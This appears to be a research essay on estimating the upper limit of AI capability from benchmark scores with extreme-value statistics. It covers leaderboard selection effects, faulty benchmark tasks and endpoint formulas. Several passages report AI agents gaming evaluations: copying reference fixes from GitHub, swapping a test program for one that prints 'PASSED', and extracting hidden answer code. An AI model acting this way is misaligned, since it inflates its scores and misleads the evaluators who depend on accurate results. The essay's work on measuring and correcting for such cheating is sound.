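*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers tested many model variants in private on Chatbot Arena and published only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. The researchers analyzed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers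 work for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much extra submissions can raise the top score. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants.

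Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Overlapping intervals don't rule out the winner's curse, which arises from ordinary noise, but Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect, just as a rerun does. Arena is also right that picking the best of several different variants can find a better model. That part of the gain is legitimate elicitation, so an estimate of the ceiling should subtract only the part due to luck. Arena said that if more than ten models were tested in parallel before release, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

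Private variants resemble each other, so luck raises the top score of 27 variants less than that of 27 independent attempts. Yang and Chen calculate that the 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts, depending on how closely their scores are correlated. They also checked 394 claims that one model beat the next on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the difference was not statistically significant, even assuming no hidden variants.

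### Points gained by cheating

Repeated runs average out luck, but they don't remove points gained by using leaked answers or exploiting the grader. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 software tasks. With internet access, one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. The original grader ran in the same environment as the agent, so a script that changed no source code could get full marks by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Blocking the network doesn't stop a model from using answers it remembers from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of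 the problem statement for some tasks.

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts and how much they gain from them. The researchers ran three open models on two software benchmarks, with and without internet access, and with and without an instruction to work out the solution independently. The same three models then read the logs and decided by majority vote whether the agent had tried a shortcut. People who checked a sample of the logs reached the same verdict in 87.8 percent of cases.

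On SWE-bench Multilingual, with internet access and the standard prompt, the agents tried a shortcut in 61 to 90 percent of runs. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, passed 89.6 percent of its runs, and in 72.1 percent of all runs it passed using a successful shortcut. When told to work independently, it still passed 76.9 percent, so most of the shortcuts had been unnecessary and cheating had raised its score by about 13 points. Subtracting every pass that used a successful shortcut would have left a score of 17.5 percent, far below what the model could do. On DeepSWE, the other benchmark, the instruction to work independently changed pass rates by at most 5.6 points.

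A team that forgets to tell its agent to use valid methods, or leaves the network open, will tend to get the top score. As *Decision System Engineering* notes, when evaluators have different biases, the winner is selected partly for bias. The instruction isn't always enough to prevent cheating. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the judges counted 57.1 percent of runs by seven frontier agents as cheating, and a prompt stressing valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points.

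One invalid score can ruin an extrapolation. A crude estimate of the upper endpoint adds the gap between the top two scores to the best score. For the five teams, this gives 52 + 3 = 55. Suppose a sixth team's agent solves 50 tasks and copies the answers to 20 more. The estimate becomes 70 + 18 = 88. Without the copying, the team would have scored 50 and the estimate would have been 54, so the 20 copied answers raised the estimate by 34 points.

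METR (2026) had the same problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the higher estimate is far outside the test's range. The lower estimate may be too low, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. Rerunning those tasks with the shortcut removed would give a better estimate than either way of counting.

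### Tasks with faulty tests

Some tasks reject correct solutions, so an honest agent cannot score 100 percent. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. If all 82 were impossible, an honest agent could score at most 84 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes.

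OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 27.4 percent of tasks, and a separate review by engineers flagged 34.1 percent. The best models had already scored 80.3 percent, above the 70 percent that would be the maximum if every broken task were impossible. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete solutions, and agents may have passed others by guessing, remembering or copying. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100 percent therefore doesn't give the maximum possible score.

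Weak tests raise scores by accepting incorrect solutions. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS project wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. The stricter tests rejected about 20 percent of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

Dan and colleagues went further and repaired SWE-Bench Pro. They fixed 391 tasks and discarded 89. A second engineer solved each task whose instructions had been revised, using only the text. The best system then solved 99.4 percent of the remaining 642 tasks. Part of the rise came from clearer instructions, which state details agents previously had to guess. The models may also have seen the public solutions in training. But flawed tasks clearly caused some of the failures that all the systems shared. In one task, the hidden test expected an application's name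 without its ".app" ending, but the instructions didn't say so, and no system passed. Once the instructions included this detail, all five systems tested solved the task.

An audit of the tasks can distinguish such failures from a shortfall shared by the teams or a limit of the model. It can also rule out a high ceiling, which extra scores from similar teams cannot do. If the audit showed that 15 of the 100 invented tasks reject every solution an honest agent could produce, the ceiling could not be 90.

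## Formulas that extrapolate to an upper limit

Extrapolation needs only the teams' scores, whereas auditing tasks takes engineers and access to the tests. Statisticians have long used the highest values in a sample to estimate a limit that nobody has observed, such as the longest possible human life or the year a species died out. Their formulas can be used to estimate the upper endpoint of elicitation teams' scores. That endpoint is the ceiling minus the shared shortfall, so in the five-team example a perfect formula would return 55 whether the ceiling was 55 or 90.

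### Three limiting shapes

Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many independent draws. The best score rises as teams are added, so the theory shifts and rescales it to keep it in a fixed range. If the rescaled best then settles into any stable distribution, that distribution must have the form

chance that the rescaled best is at most x = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The number ξ is the shape parameter, and its sign separates three cases.

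| Shape parameter ξ | Name | Examples | Upper endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Fréchet | Pareto, Cauchy | None |
| 0 | Gumbel | Normal, exponential, lognormal | Usually none, sometimes finite |
| Below 0 | Weibull | Uniform, beta | Always finite |

When ξ is negative, the bracket shrinks to zero at x = 1/|ξ| and the chance reaches 1, so no score can lie beyond that point. When ξ is positive, the bracket keeps growing and the chance approaches 1 without reaching it. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), which also never reaches 1. In the original units, the endpoint for negative ξ is μ + σ/|ξ|, where μ and σ are the distribution's location and scale. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, restate this result and add that a single maximum isn't enough to estimate the three parameters, so an analyst needs several of the top values.

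The power law used earlier for the best score sets the chance of landing within d of the endpoint at (d/w)^a, where a is the tail exponent. It has ξ = −1/a, so uniform scores (a = 1) have ξ = −1, and a = 5 gives ξ = −0.2. As a grows, fewer teams get near the endpoint and ξ approaches zero.

Only a negative shape parameter ξ guarantees a finite endpoint. When ξ is exactly zero, the endpoint can be finite or infinite. *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* (Fraga Alves and Neves, 2013) studies distributions with ξ = 0 and a finite endpoint. In one example, the chance of landing within d of the endpoint falls like e^(−1/d) as d shrinks, which is faster than any power of d. An earlier analysis of athletics records gave no estimate for several ultimate records because the estimated shape was too close to zero.

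### The 100 percent mark and the choice of scale

No team can score above 100 percent, so the scores have a finite endpoint, and ξ can't be positive in the long run. The cap doesn't determine where that endpoint is, because a much weaker model would have the same cap, and its teams' scores might stop at 20 percent.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how well the best possible prompt would do on six benchmarks. They point out that the maximum score over all prompts is trivially 100 percent when every question has a fixed answer, presumably because some prompt lists the answers. A useful limit has to be specific to a particular way of searching for prompts, just as the ceiling covers only permitted methods.

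The analyst also has to choose a scale, and the choice can determine whether there seems to be a limit. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analyzed North Sea wave heights. Engineers care about both the height and the drag force on a platform, which is proportional to the height squared. The estimated ξ was −0.12 for the weekly maximum heights, which implies a greatest possible wave, but +0.11 for the squares of the same heights, which implies no limit. Neither 95 percent confidence interval included zero. The estimated 100-year wave height was 14.66 meters from the raw data and 16.27 meters from the squares.

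Squaring positive data leaves a negative or zero ξ unchanged in the limit of infinitely many draws, but Wadsworth and colleagues note that estimates shift in practice.

The usual alternative to a raw percentage score is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. If the endpoint is below 100 percent, the stretching is smooth there and ξ stays the same in the limit. If the endpoint is exactly 100 percent, it is at infinity on the log-odds scale, so a power law with exponent a becomes an exponential tail, proportional to e^(−a × log-odds), and ξ changes from −1/a to 0. An analyst who works in log-odds can therefore find a true limit of 100 percent only by converting an infinite endpoint back to a percentage.

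### Best plus gap

The simplest formula, already used in the example of the copied answers, dates from 1964 and is due to Robson and Whitlock. Ecologists use it to date extinctions. The years in which people saw the species play the part of the scores, the last sighting is the best score, and the extinction is the upper endpoint. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, give the formulas in a review of such methods. With "gap" for the distance between the top two values and c for the confidence level:

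estimate of the endpoint = best + gap

upper limit = best + c/(1 − c) × gap

At 95 percent confidence, c/(1 − c) is 0.95/0.05, so the upper limit is the best plus 19 gaps.

Adding the gap between the top two scores to the best score is a reasonable way to estimate the upper limit. If scores are uniformly distributed, for example, that gap equals on average the distance from the best score to the limit.

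Neither formula includes the number of teams, but it affects the result through the gap between the top two scores, which tends to shrink as more teams report. Neither formula uses the third, fourth or fifth score, so team E's broken setup can't distort the result as it did the normal distribution fitted to all five scores.

### Deriving the limit for other tail exponents

The factor of 19 is right for a tail exponent of 1. In 1981 de Haan extended the limit to any known exponent. He wanted to find the minimum of a function from random trials, and *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics* (de Carvalho, 2011) gives the formula for a minimum, with signs that change for a maximum.

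Let s₁ be the distance from the best score to the endpoint and s₂ the distance from the runner-up to the endpoint. Once the runner-up's score is fixed, the best score is simply a draw that landed somewhere above it. Under the power law, the chance that such a draw lands within r × s₂ of the endpoint, for r between 0 and 1, is

(r × s₂/w)^a ÷ (s₂/w)^a = r^a

The unknown width w cancels, and so does s₂. The ratio s₁/s₂ is therefore at most r with probability r^a, whatever the endpoint.

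Nobody can observe s₁ or s₂, but their difference is the gap between the top two scores. The remaining distance, measured in gaps, is s₁/(s₂ − s₁). It is at most x exactly when s₁/s₂ is at most x/(1 + x), so

chance that the endpoint is within x gaps of the best = (x/(1 + x))^a

Setting this chance to 0.95 and solving for x gives de Haan's limit:

upper limit = best + gap / (0.95^(−1/a) − 1)

For a = 1, the divisor is 1/19 and the formula reduces to Robson and Whitlock's limit. For a = 2, the formula adds about 38 gaps to the top score, and for a = 5 about 97. The limit is higher for larger exponents because few teams then score near the endpoint, so the top two scores can be close together but still far below it.

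Robson and Whitlock's point estimate, the best score plus one gap, corresponds to x = 1 in the same expression. The chance that the endpoint is below this estimate is therefore (1/2)^a. That is one half for uniform scores (a = 1), a quarter for a = 2, and about 3 percent for a = 5.

Using the wrong exponent also makes the upper limit less reliable. If the true exponent is 5 and an analyst adds 19 gaps, the endpoint is below the limit in 77 percent of cases, or (19/20)^5, instead of 95 percent.

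### The five teams

With a gap of 3 between teams A and B, Robson and Whitlock's estimate of the endpoint is again 55. Their 95 percent upper limit is 52 + 19 × 3 = 109, which is above the benchmark's maximum score of 100. The next table gives the limits for other exponents and confidence levels.

| Tail exponent | Gaps added at 95% | 50% limit | 80% limit | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9 | 53 | 57 | 80 |
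| 1 | 19 | 55 | 64 | 109 |
| 2 | 38 | 59 | 77 | 167 |
| 5 | 97 | 72 | 118 | 343 |

Scores can't exceed 100, so an upper limit above 100 rules nothing out. For a = 1, the formula gives only 94 percent confidence that the endpoint is below 100, which was certain before any team started. Only an exponent below 1 gives a 95 percent limit below 100 here, and we can't tell from five scores which row of the table applies.

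The limit looks more plausible when it is computed in log-odds. On that scale A and B are 0.12 apart. The best score plus one gap still converts back to 55 percent, but the best score plus 19 gaps converts back to 91 percent instead of 109. The scores contain no more information than before. Any data would give a limit below 100 percent in log-odds, so getting one is not evidence that the limit is accurate.

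The gap of 3 is also uncertain. If each team ran the benchmark once with a standard error of 2.9 points, the difference between two given teams' scores has a standard error of about 4.1 points. Multiplying that by 19 gives 78 points. If B had solved one more task, the upper limit would have been 90, and with two more it would have been 71.

Extinction records have the same problem. EDE's *Estimating extinction dates from sighting records*, a guide to a software package, uses the example of an invented species whose last two sightings were in 1933 and 1936. The gap is again 3, and adding 19 gaps to 1936 gives 1993. Four methods that use more of the record put the extinction date, or the first year in which survival becomes implausible, between 1940 and 1944. The guide lists 1993 as a point estimate, but by the formulas in McCrea's review it is the 95 percent upper limit, and the point estimate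 would be 1939. Either way, the guide's advice is sound. The method "rests entirely on the last interval", so it should serve as a sanity check and not as the main estimate.

### Fits to many top scores

Using more than two scores should reduce this dependence on one gap. *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution* (Hall, 1982) proposed an estimator that uses more of the top values as the sample grows. It improved on earlier estimators that used a fixed number of top values. Such methods can also estimate the shape parameter, so the analyst doesn't need to know it beforehand.

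The generalized Pareto method starts from a high threshold u and looks only at the scores above it. Far enough up, extreme-value theory gives

chance that a score above u exceeds it by more than y = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β is a scale. The analyst finds the ξ and β that make the observed excesses most probable. If ξ comes out negative, the estimated endpoint is u + β/|ξ|.

A moment estimator skips the search for the most probable values. The analyst takes the average excess over the threshold, m₁, and the average squared excess, m₂, and computes

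ξ = 1 − ½ / (1 − m₁²/m₂)

endpoint = threshold + m₁ × (1 + 1/|ξ|), if ξ is negative

With team E's score of 30 as the threshold, the other four teams exceed it by 22, 19, 17 and 11, and the estimated endpoint is 49.2. With team D's 41 as the threshold, the estimate is 50.4. Both are lower than the 52 that team A has already scored. Fraga Alves and Neves warn that the usual estimators for negative ξ can fall below the observed maximum. With team C's 47 as the threshold, the estimate is 52.1, which would leave almost no headroom.

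Their own estimator, which they call the general endpoint estimator in later work, can't. It adds a weighted average of differences between lower-ranked scores to the best score:

endpoint = best + Σ weightᵢ × (score at rank k + 1 − score at rank k + 1 + i), for i from 0 to k − 1

weightᵢ = ln((k + i + 1)/(k + i)) / ln 2

The weights add up to 1, and the formula uses scores down to rank 2k. You can use it without estimating ξ, and with enough data it converges to the endpoint whenever ξ is zero or negative. For five teams, k can be at most 2. The weights are then 0.585 and 0.415, the first difference is zero, and the second is C's score minus D's, so the estimate is 52 + 0.415 × 6 = 54.5. This is close to 55, but for a poor reason, because the amount added to 52 depends only on the gap between C and D. If D had scored 31 instead of 41, the estimate would have been 58.6, even with the same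 scores for the best three teams.

### How much data the fits need

*A general estimator for the right endpoint* (Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário, 2014) compared the three methods on simulated samples of 1,000 draws from distributions with known endpoints. The generalized Pareto and moment estimates were very unstable when they used fewer than about 100 top values. With ξ = −0.2, the instability sometimes continued up to about 300 values. The general estimator varied much less, though its error grew as it used more values.

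The estimates had large errors even with 1,000 draws. In one of the simulated distributions, with an endpoint of 1 and a tail exponent of 5, the highest draw was on average 0.187 below the endpoint. The generalized Pareto fit did best, missing by 0.095 on average. On a benchmark, that would be an error of nearly 10 points after 1,000 independent teams. This figure understates the error to expect in practice, because the researchers picked the number of top values that minimized the error, which requires knowing the true endpoint.

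The same paper applies the methods to the lifetimes of 1,272 women who lived to at least 110. The results of the generalized Pareto fit depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold age | Women above it | Estimated limit of the lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,272 | 135 |
| 111 | 639 | 131 |
| 112 | 338 | 142 |
| 113 | 164 | 191 |
| 114 | 82 | None |

With 82 women, the estimated ξ was positive, so the fit implied no limit to human life. With the top 487 values, the number the researchers preferred, the general estimator put the limit at 122.9 years, about half a year above the record of 122.4, with a 95 percent upper bound of 133. An estimate can therefore be steady partly because it stays near the observed maximum.

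As a rule of thumb, Gruffaz and colleagues recommend setting k, the number of top values, to the square root of the sample size, which is about two for five teams. The other two methods were very unstable with fewer than 100 top values, and reaching 100 under this rule would require 10,000 teams.

Spangher and colleagues had the opposite problem when they estimated the endpoint of the scores their prompts achieved. On every benchmark, the fitted tail ended exactly at the best observed score, so they dropped the method. Generalized Pareto fits can do this because, when ξ is below −1, the fitted density rises without bound at the endpoint, so the likelihood grows without limit as the endpoint moves down to the best score. Such a fit is not evidence of zero headroom, since its endpoint is just the best observed score.

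### Ties and wide gaps

The gap formulas give the same false result whenever two teams tie for first place, because they add a multiple of the gap between the top two scores, and that gap is zero. In Palisade's first competition, several agents solved 19 of the 20 tasks, so the estimate and the 95 percent limit are both 19. The limit stays at 19 for any confidence level and any exponent, even if a later agent would solve the last task easily.

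The derivation assumes continuous scores, for which ties have probability zero. McCrea and colleagues list continuous observation and independence among the requirements of the extinction methods. Benchmark scores are whole numbers of tasks, so ties are common, especially near full marks. Two agents that tie at 19 tasks might differ by half a task when their scores are averaged over many runs. Multiplying that gap by 19 gives 9.5 tasks, which again rules out no score on a 20-task benchmark.

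A milder version of the same error can occur when teams share a scaffold, because sharing one can shrink the gap between scores and make the estimated limit too low.

A large gap causes the opposite error, an upper limit too high to be useful. In Palisade's second competition, the top two agents solved 20 and 5 of 62 tasks. The estimate is 20 + 15 = 35 tasks, and the 95 percent upper limit is 20 + 19 × 15 = 305. Capping the limit at 62 makes it possible but uninformative. The estimate of 35 is no better founded, because the agents that scored 5 and below ran on a scaffold that couldn't connect to most of the tasks, and the gap mainly reflects that missing connection.

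### What a handful of teams can support

Suppose scores are uniform over a range of 30 points. The average gap between the top two of n teams is 30/(n + 1), so five teams give a 95 percent limit that is on average 95 points above the best score. Reducing that average to 10 points takes 56 independent teams, or about 2,600 if the tail exponent is 2. Methods that use more of the top scores could require fewer teams, but still more than five.

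More draws help little if the best results come from a rare trick. De Carvalho tested de Haan's interval on the Easom function, which is nearly flat except for a narrow dip to −1. With 10,000 random draws, the lowest value found averaged −0.33 and the 95 percent limit averaged −4.55. With 500,000 draws, these averages were −0.96 and −1.65. For smoother functions, the interval was already narrow at 10,000 draws.

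With few teams, a weaker claim can be defensible. If outside evidence puts the exponent near 1, and each team has averaged enough runs to make the gap reliable, the top scores of 52 and 49 support an 80 percent upper limit of 64 on what similar teams could reach. They don't support a 95 percent limit or an estimate of the exponent, and a tie would not establish that there is zero headroom. The limit of 64 also doesn't apply to a team with a method that the first five all lacked. If the model's ceiling is 90 and teams without that method all fall short by at least 35 points, they can reach at most 55. The limit of 64 is then correct for those teams but 26 points below what the model can do.

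## How endpoint extrapolation has performed in practice

The simulations that tested these formulas sampled from distributions with known endpoints. Researchers in several fields have also extrapolated from real searches. Sometimes they could check the result against the known optimum, or check a forecast from a small sample against a much larger sample.

### Repeated searches in operations research

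Operations researchers look for the shortest delivery route or the cheapest factory layout among far more possibilities than a computer can check. Local search, a common method, starts from a random solution and makes small changes until none improves it. Different starting points lead to different solutions, so researchers restart the search many times and keep the best one. The restarts are like elicitation teams working below an unknown ceiling, which here is the optimum.

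Each restart of a search returns the best of the many solutions it examined. Extreme-value theory therefore suggests that the results of many restarts roughly follow a Weibull distribution, the extreme-value type that always has a finite endpoint. The fitted endpoint is an estimate of the optimum. McRoberts (1971), in *A Search Model for Evaluating Combinatorially Explosive Problems*, used such estimates to decide whether a search was worth continuing. Golden and Alt (1979), in *Interval estimation of a global optimum for large combinatorial problems*, studied confidence intervals. They considered earlier point estimates accurate but called intervals considerably more difficult.

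*Statistical Inference with Large Combinatorial Problems* proposed pooling the solutions from several search methods into one sample, much as an analyst might pool scores from teams with different scaffolds. But if one method can reach solutions that the others can't, the pooled results don't come from a single population. If many restarts reach the same best solution, it may well be the optimum, but the procedure discards this evidence by deleting repeated solutions before the fit.

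How well the estimates worked depended on the problem. Derigs (1985), in *Using Confidence Limits for the Global Optimum in Combinatorial Optimization*, ran extensive experiments on two hard problems, the traveling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and the quadratic assignment problem (placing facilities so that traffic between them costs as little as possible). He concluded that statistical bounds were highly useful for quadratic assignment, where simple formulas did about as well as maximum-likelihood fits. He drew no such conclusion for the traveling salesman problem in his summary.

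The approach never became standard. Carling and Meng (2015), in *Confidence in heuristic solutions?*, called this branch of the literature small and "almost dormant". Velasco, Guerrero and Hospitaler (2022), in *Can the global optimum of a combinatorial optimization problem be reliably estimated*, questioned the approach's reliability.

### The limit of a search method

Even a perfect estimate of the endpoint may miss the optimum. Masuyama, Dan and Umetani (2022), in *Curse of Scale-Freeness*, point out that the endpoint is guaranteed to equal the optimum only if the number of possible solutions is finite and the search method can reach the optimum from some starting point. Otherwise, the endpoint may be finite but worse than the optimum, and for elicitation teams that gap is the shared shortfall.

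Masuyama and his coauthors also measured how much the search method matters. They took five traveling salesman problems with more than 10,000 cities each and compared the routes they found with the known optimum. Three of their algorithms began every search from a new random route. After a million restarts, their best routes were more than 1 percent longer than the optimum. Three other algorithms began each search from a slightly altered copy of the best route so far. Their best routes were within 0.5 percent of the optimum in every trial, and within 0.1 percent in some.

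More random restarts would have closed the gap only slowly. On 100 smaller problems with 1,000 cities, the gap shrank as a power of the number of restarts, as it does for scores with a power-law tail. The experiments don't settle whether random restarts have a worse endpoint or approach the same one very slowly. Either way, changing the method improved the result more than the first million restarts had.

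### A physics problem with some known answers

*A thrust to trust minimum thrust* (Cacciari, 2025) provides a more direct check. Thrust measures how closely the particles from a collision line up along a single axis. Cacciari looked for the arrangement of a given number of particles with the lowest thrust, or equivalently the highest 1 − thrust. He ran an optimizer many times for each number of particles and fitted a Weibull distribution for particle counts where the runs disagreed.

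| Particles | Runs that found the best value | Best value found | Fitted endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 100 | 0.45399 | – |
| 8 | 56 of 500 | 0.47944 | – |
| 9 | 12 of 500 | 0.48343 | 0.48361 ± 0.00007 |
| 11 | 2 of 100 | 0.48762 | 0.48768 ± 0.00012 |
| 13 | 1 of 500 | 0.48988 | 0.48984 ± 0.00008 |
| 15 | 1 of 500 | 0.49255 | 0.49260 ± 0.00024 |

The rows up to 11 particles come from one optimizer and the last two from another. Exact answers exist for three, four and five particles, and the runs matched them to every decimal place. The fitted endpoint for 13 particles is slightly below a value that a run had already reached, as happened with the moment estimator for the five teams.

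The nine-particle case is the most puzzling. The fit implies that a better arrangement exists, but 11 of 500 runs of the second optimizer stopped at the same value as the first, to nine decimal places, and the fit to the second optimizer's results gave no sign of anything higher. Cacciari leaves open whether a better arrangement exists. Two different optimizers are very unlikely to agree to nine decimals by chance, so their agreement is much better evidence of a limit than several agents tying at 19 of 20 tasks. But the limit could still be in the optimizers rather than the problem. Cacciari warns that a few deep local optima may attract many runs and distort the distribution.

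An earlier study used two other kinds of optimizer on the same problem, and its researchers warned that their best values might be only lower bounds. Cacciari's best values are higher by 0.14 percent for six particles and by almost 1 percent for 14.

### Why a smooth peak has a predictable tail

Theory describes how results become rarer near the optimum for random searches over hyperparameters, but not for restarted searches. In random searches, the tail exponent is half of g, the effective number of hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues derive this in full and show which hyperparameters count toward g.

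Near the best settings, the score is roughly quadratic:

score ≈ peak − ½ × (λ₁x₁² + … + λ_g x_g²)

Here x₁ to x_g are distances from the best settings along g separate directions, and λᵢ is the curvature in direction i. The settings that score within d of the peak fill an ellipsoid whose half-width in direction i is √(2d/λᵢ). The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to d^(g/2), and so is the chance that a random search lands inside it.

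The curvatures affect the constant in front but not the exponent. A direction with no curvature doesn't count toward the effective number of hyperparameters, because moving along it doesn't change the score. This is why the effective number is smaller than the number of hyperparameters in the search. The image classifier ResNet18 had an effective number of two in a search over seven hyperparameters, and the text classifier DeBERTaV3 had one in a search over five.

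### The noisy quadratic distribution

Training the same settings again with a different random seed gives a slightly different score. Lourie's team therefore added noise to the model:

score = Q + E

chance that Q is within d of the peak = (d/w)^(g/2)

Q is the average score of a randomly chosen setting, w is the width of Q's range, and E is normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation everywhere near the peak. The sum Q + E follows what is called the noisy quadratic distribution, which has four parameters: the two ends of Q's range, the effective number g, and the size of the noise.

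The fit has an advantage over the gap formulas because it is designed to separate the peak from luck. Suppose teams' true averages are uniform between 25 and 55, and each score has a standard error of 2.9 points. About 4 percent of teams would then report more than 55, although no team's true average is that high. An analyst who ignores noise would take those scores as proof of an endpoint above 55. A noisy quadratic sets no upper limit on single scores, and the quantity to estimate is the top of Q's range, which is the average score of the best settings.

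The researchers tested the noisy quadratic distribution in three settings. They trained a small Llama language model on web text, DeBERTaV3 on a language-understanding task and ResNet18 on images, each with 1,024 random configurations. The distribution closely fitted the better-scoring part of each set of results.

They then drew 48 of the 1,024 results in each setting and tried to forecast the rest of the search. Confidence bands that assume no particular shape for the curve became useless after eight tries, while the bands from the noisy quadratic extended past 48. The noisy quadratic's bands were narrower, but they contained the true curve wherever the wider ones did. The noisy quadratic improved the central estimates much less. It mostly smoothed the curve through the 48 results, and both methods erred in a similar way when the sample was unrepresentative. Three tests are also few, since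 with three independent bands at 80 percent confidence, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one misses the true curve.

### Where elicitation teams differ from random search

This success depends on the researchers' ability to draw every configuration from one fixed distribution, independently of earlier results. Elicitation teams start from setups that have worked before, so many try similar approaches and few try an unusual one, however good it might be. If hardly anyone searches near the peak, scores become sparse well below it, and the fit will tend to underestimate the peak.

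Teams also learn by fixing what went wrong in the model's failed attempts and studying each other's reports. Later scores therefore tend to be higher, and a distribution fitted to the early scores doesn't describe the later ones.

The hardest condition to meet is that the search space must contain the best settings. A generous range is enough for a learning rate, but no team can include a tool that nobody has invented. The theory allows for several separate peaks, such as one for setups with a debugger and one for setups without. If every team lacks the debugger, though, even a perfect fit describes only the lower peak.

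A single team could satisfy the conditions better than a group of teams. It could randomly choose settings for its own scaffold, such as the number of parallel attempts and the length of the memory, and fit a noisy quadratic to the results. This would estimate how much more the team could gain by tuning that scaffold. At METR's rate of about 1,000 runs per evaluation, testing 48 configurations would take 48,000 runs.

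### Forecasting rare behaviors of language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated the largest values in a sample of prompts. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether a model that behaves well in a test of 1,000 prompts would still do so once users had sent it 100,000. A prompt that fails once may succeed on another try, so they measured the chance p that each prompt produces the unwanted behavior. They then converted it to a score:

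ψ = −ln(−ln p)

This score has no upper limit, and it goes to infinity as p approaches 1. The method assumes a Gumbel tail, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above ψ) = b − cψ

The researchers fitted b and c to the ten highest scores. The most effective of n prompts should be near the point where the share is 1/n, so

forecast of the highest score among n prompts = (b + ln n)/c

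This method forecasts the best of n, not an endpoint. It doesn't estimate a limit below 100 percent because it assumes that p approaches 1 as n grows.

To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all asking how to make the substance. Each prompt had some probability of producing one specific harmful answer. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the team forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

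A simpler method fitted a normal distribution to the scores of all the prompts. It underestimated the highest p in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the method that used only the top ten. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety. The result supports leaving out low scores when estimating the maximum, as the example of team E suggested.

In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries.

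All the prompts for a substance came from the same generator with the same instructions. Jones and colleagues did not test adversaries who change their prompts in response to the model's answers, which they list as a limitation. The forecasts therefore apply to more prompts of the same kind. A good elicitation team adapts its prompts to the answers it gets, and could find a far more effective prompt much sooner than forecast.

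### Boundaries from thousands of post-trained models

Post-training is further training that turns a base model into, for example, an assistant. Many groups have post-trained the same open models and published the results, which is elicitation on an unusually large scale. One public leaderboard listed more than 600 versions of Llama-3-8B alone.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the 98th percentile of benchmark scores for each amount of computing power used to train the base model. It uses about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. The estimate is an S-shaped curve that rises with computing power and then levels off. The fit penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until about 2 percent of scores lie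 above it.

Zhang's team had several reasons for not using the highest score. It rises with the number of entries, and no later result can show what share of models should exceed it. It may also come from a single suspicious model. One version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 83 percent on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, while the next best version scored 36 percent. The team didn't investigate the cause, but they note that other groups usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated high score may reflect leaked answers or overfitting to the benchmark. Adding the gap between these scores to the higher one would put the endpoint at 130 percent.

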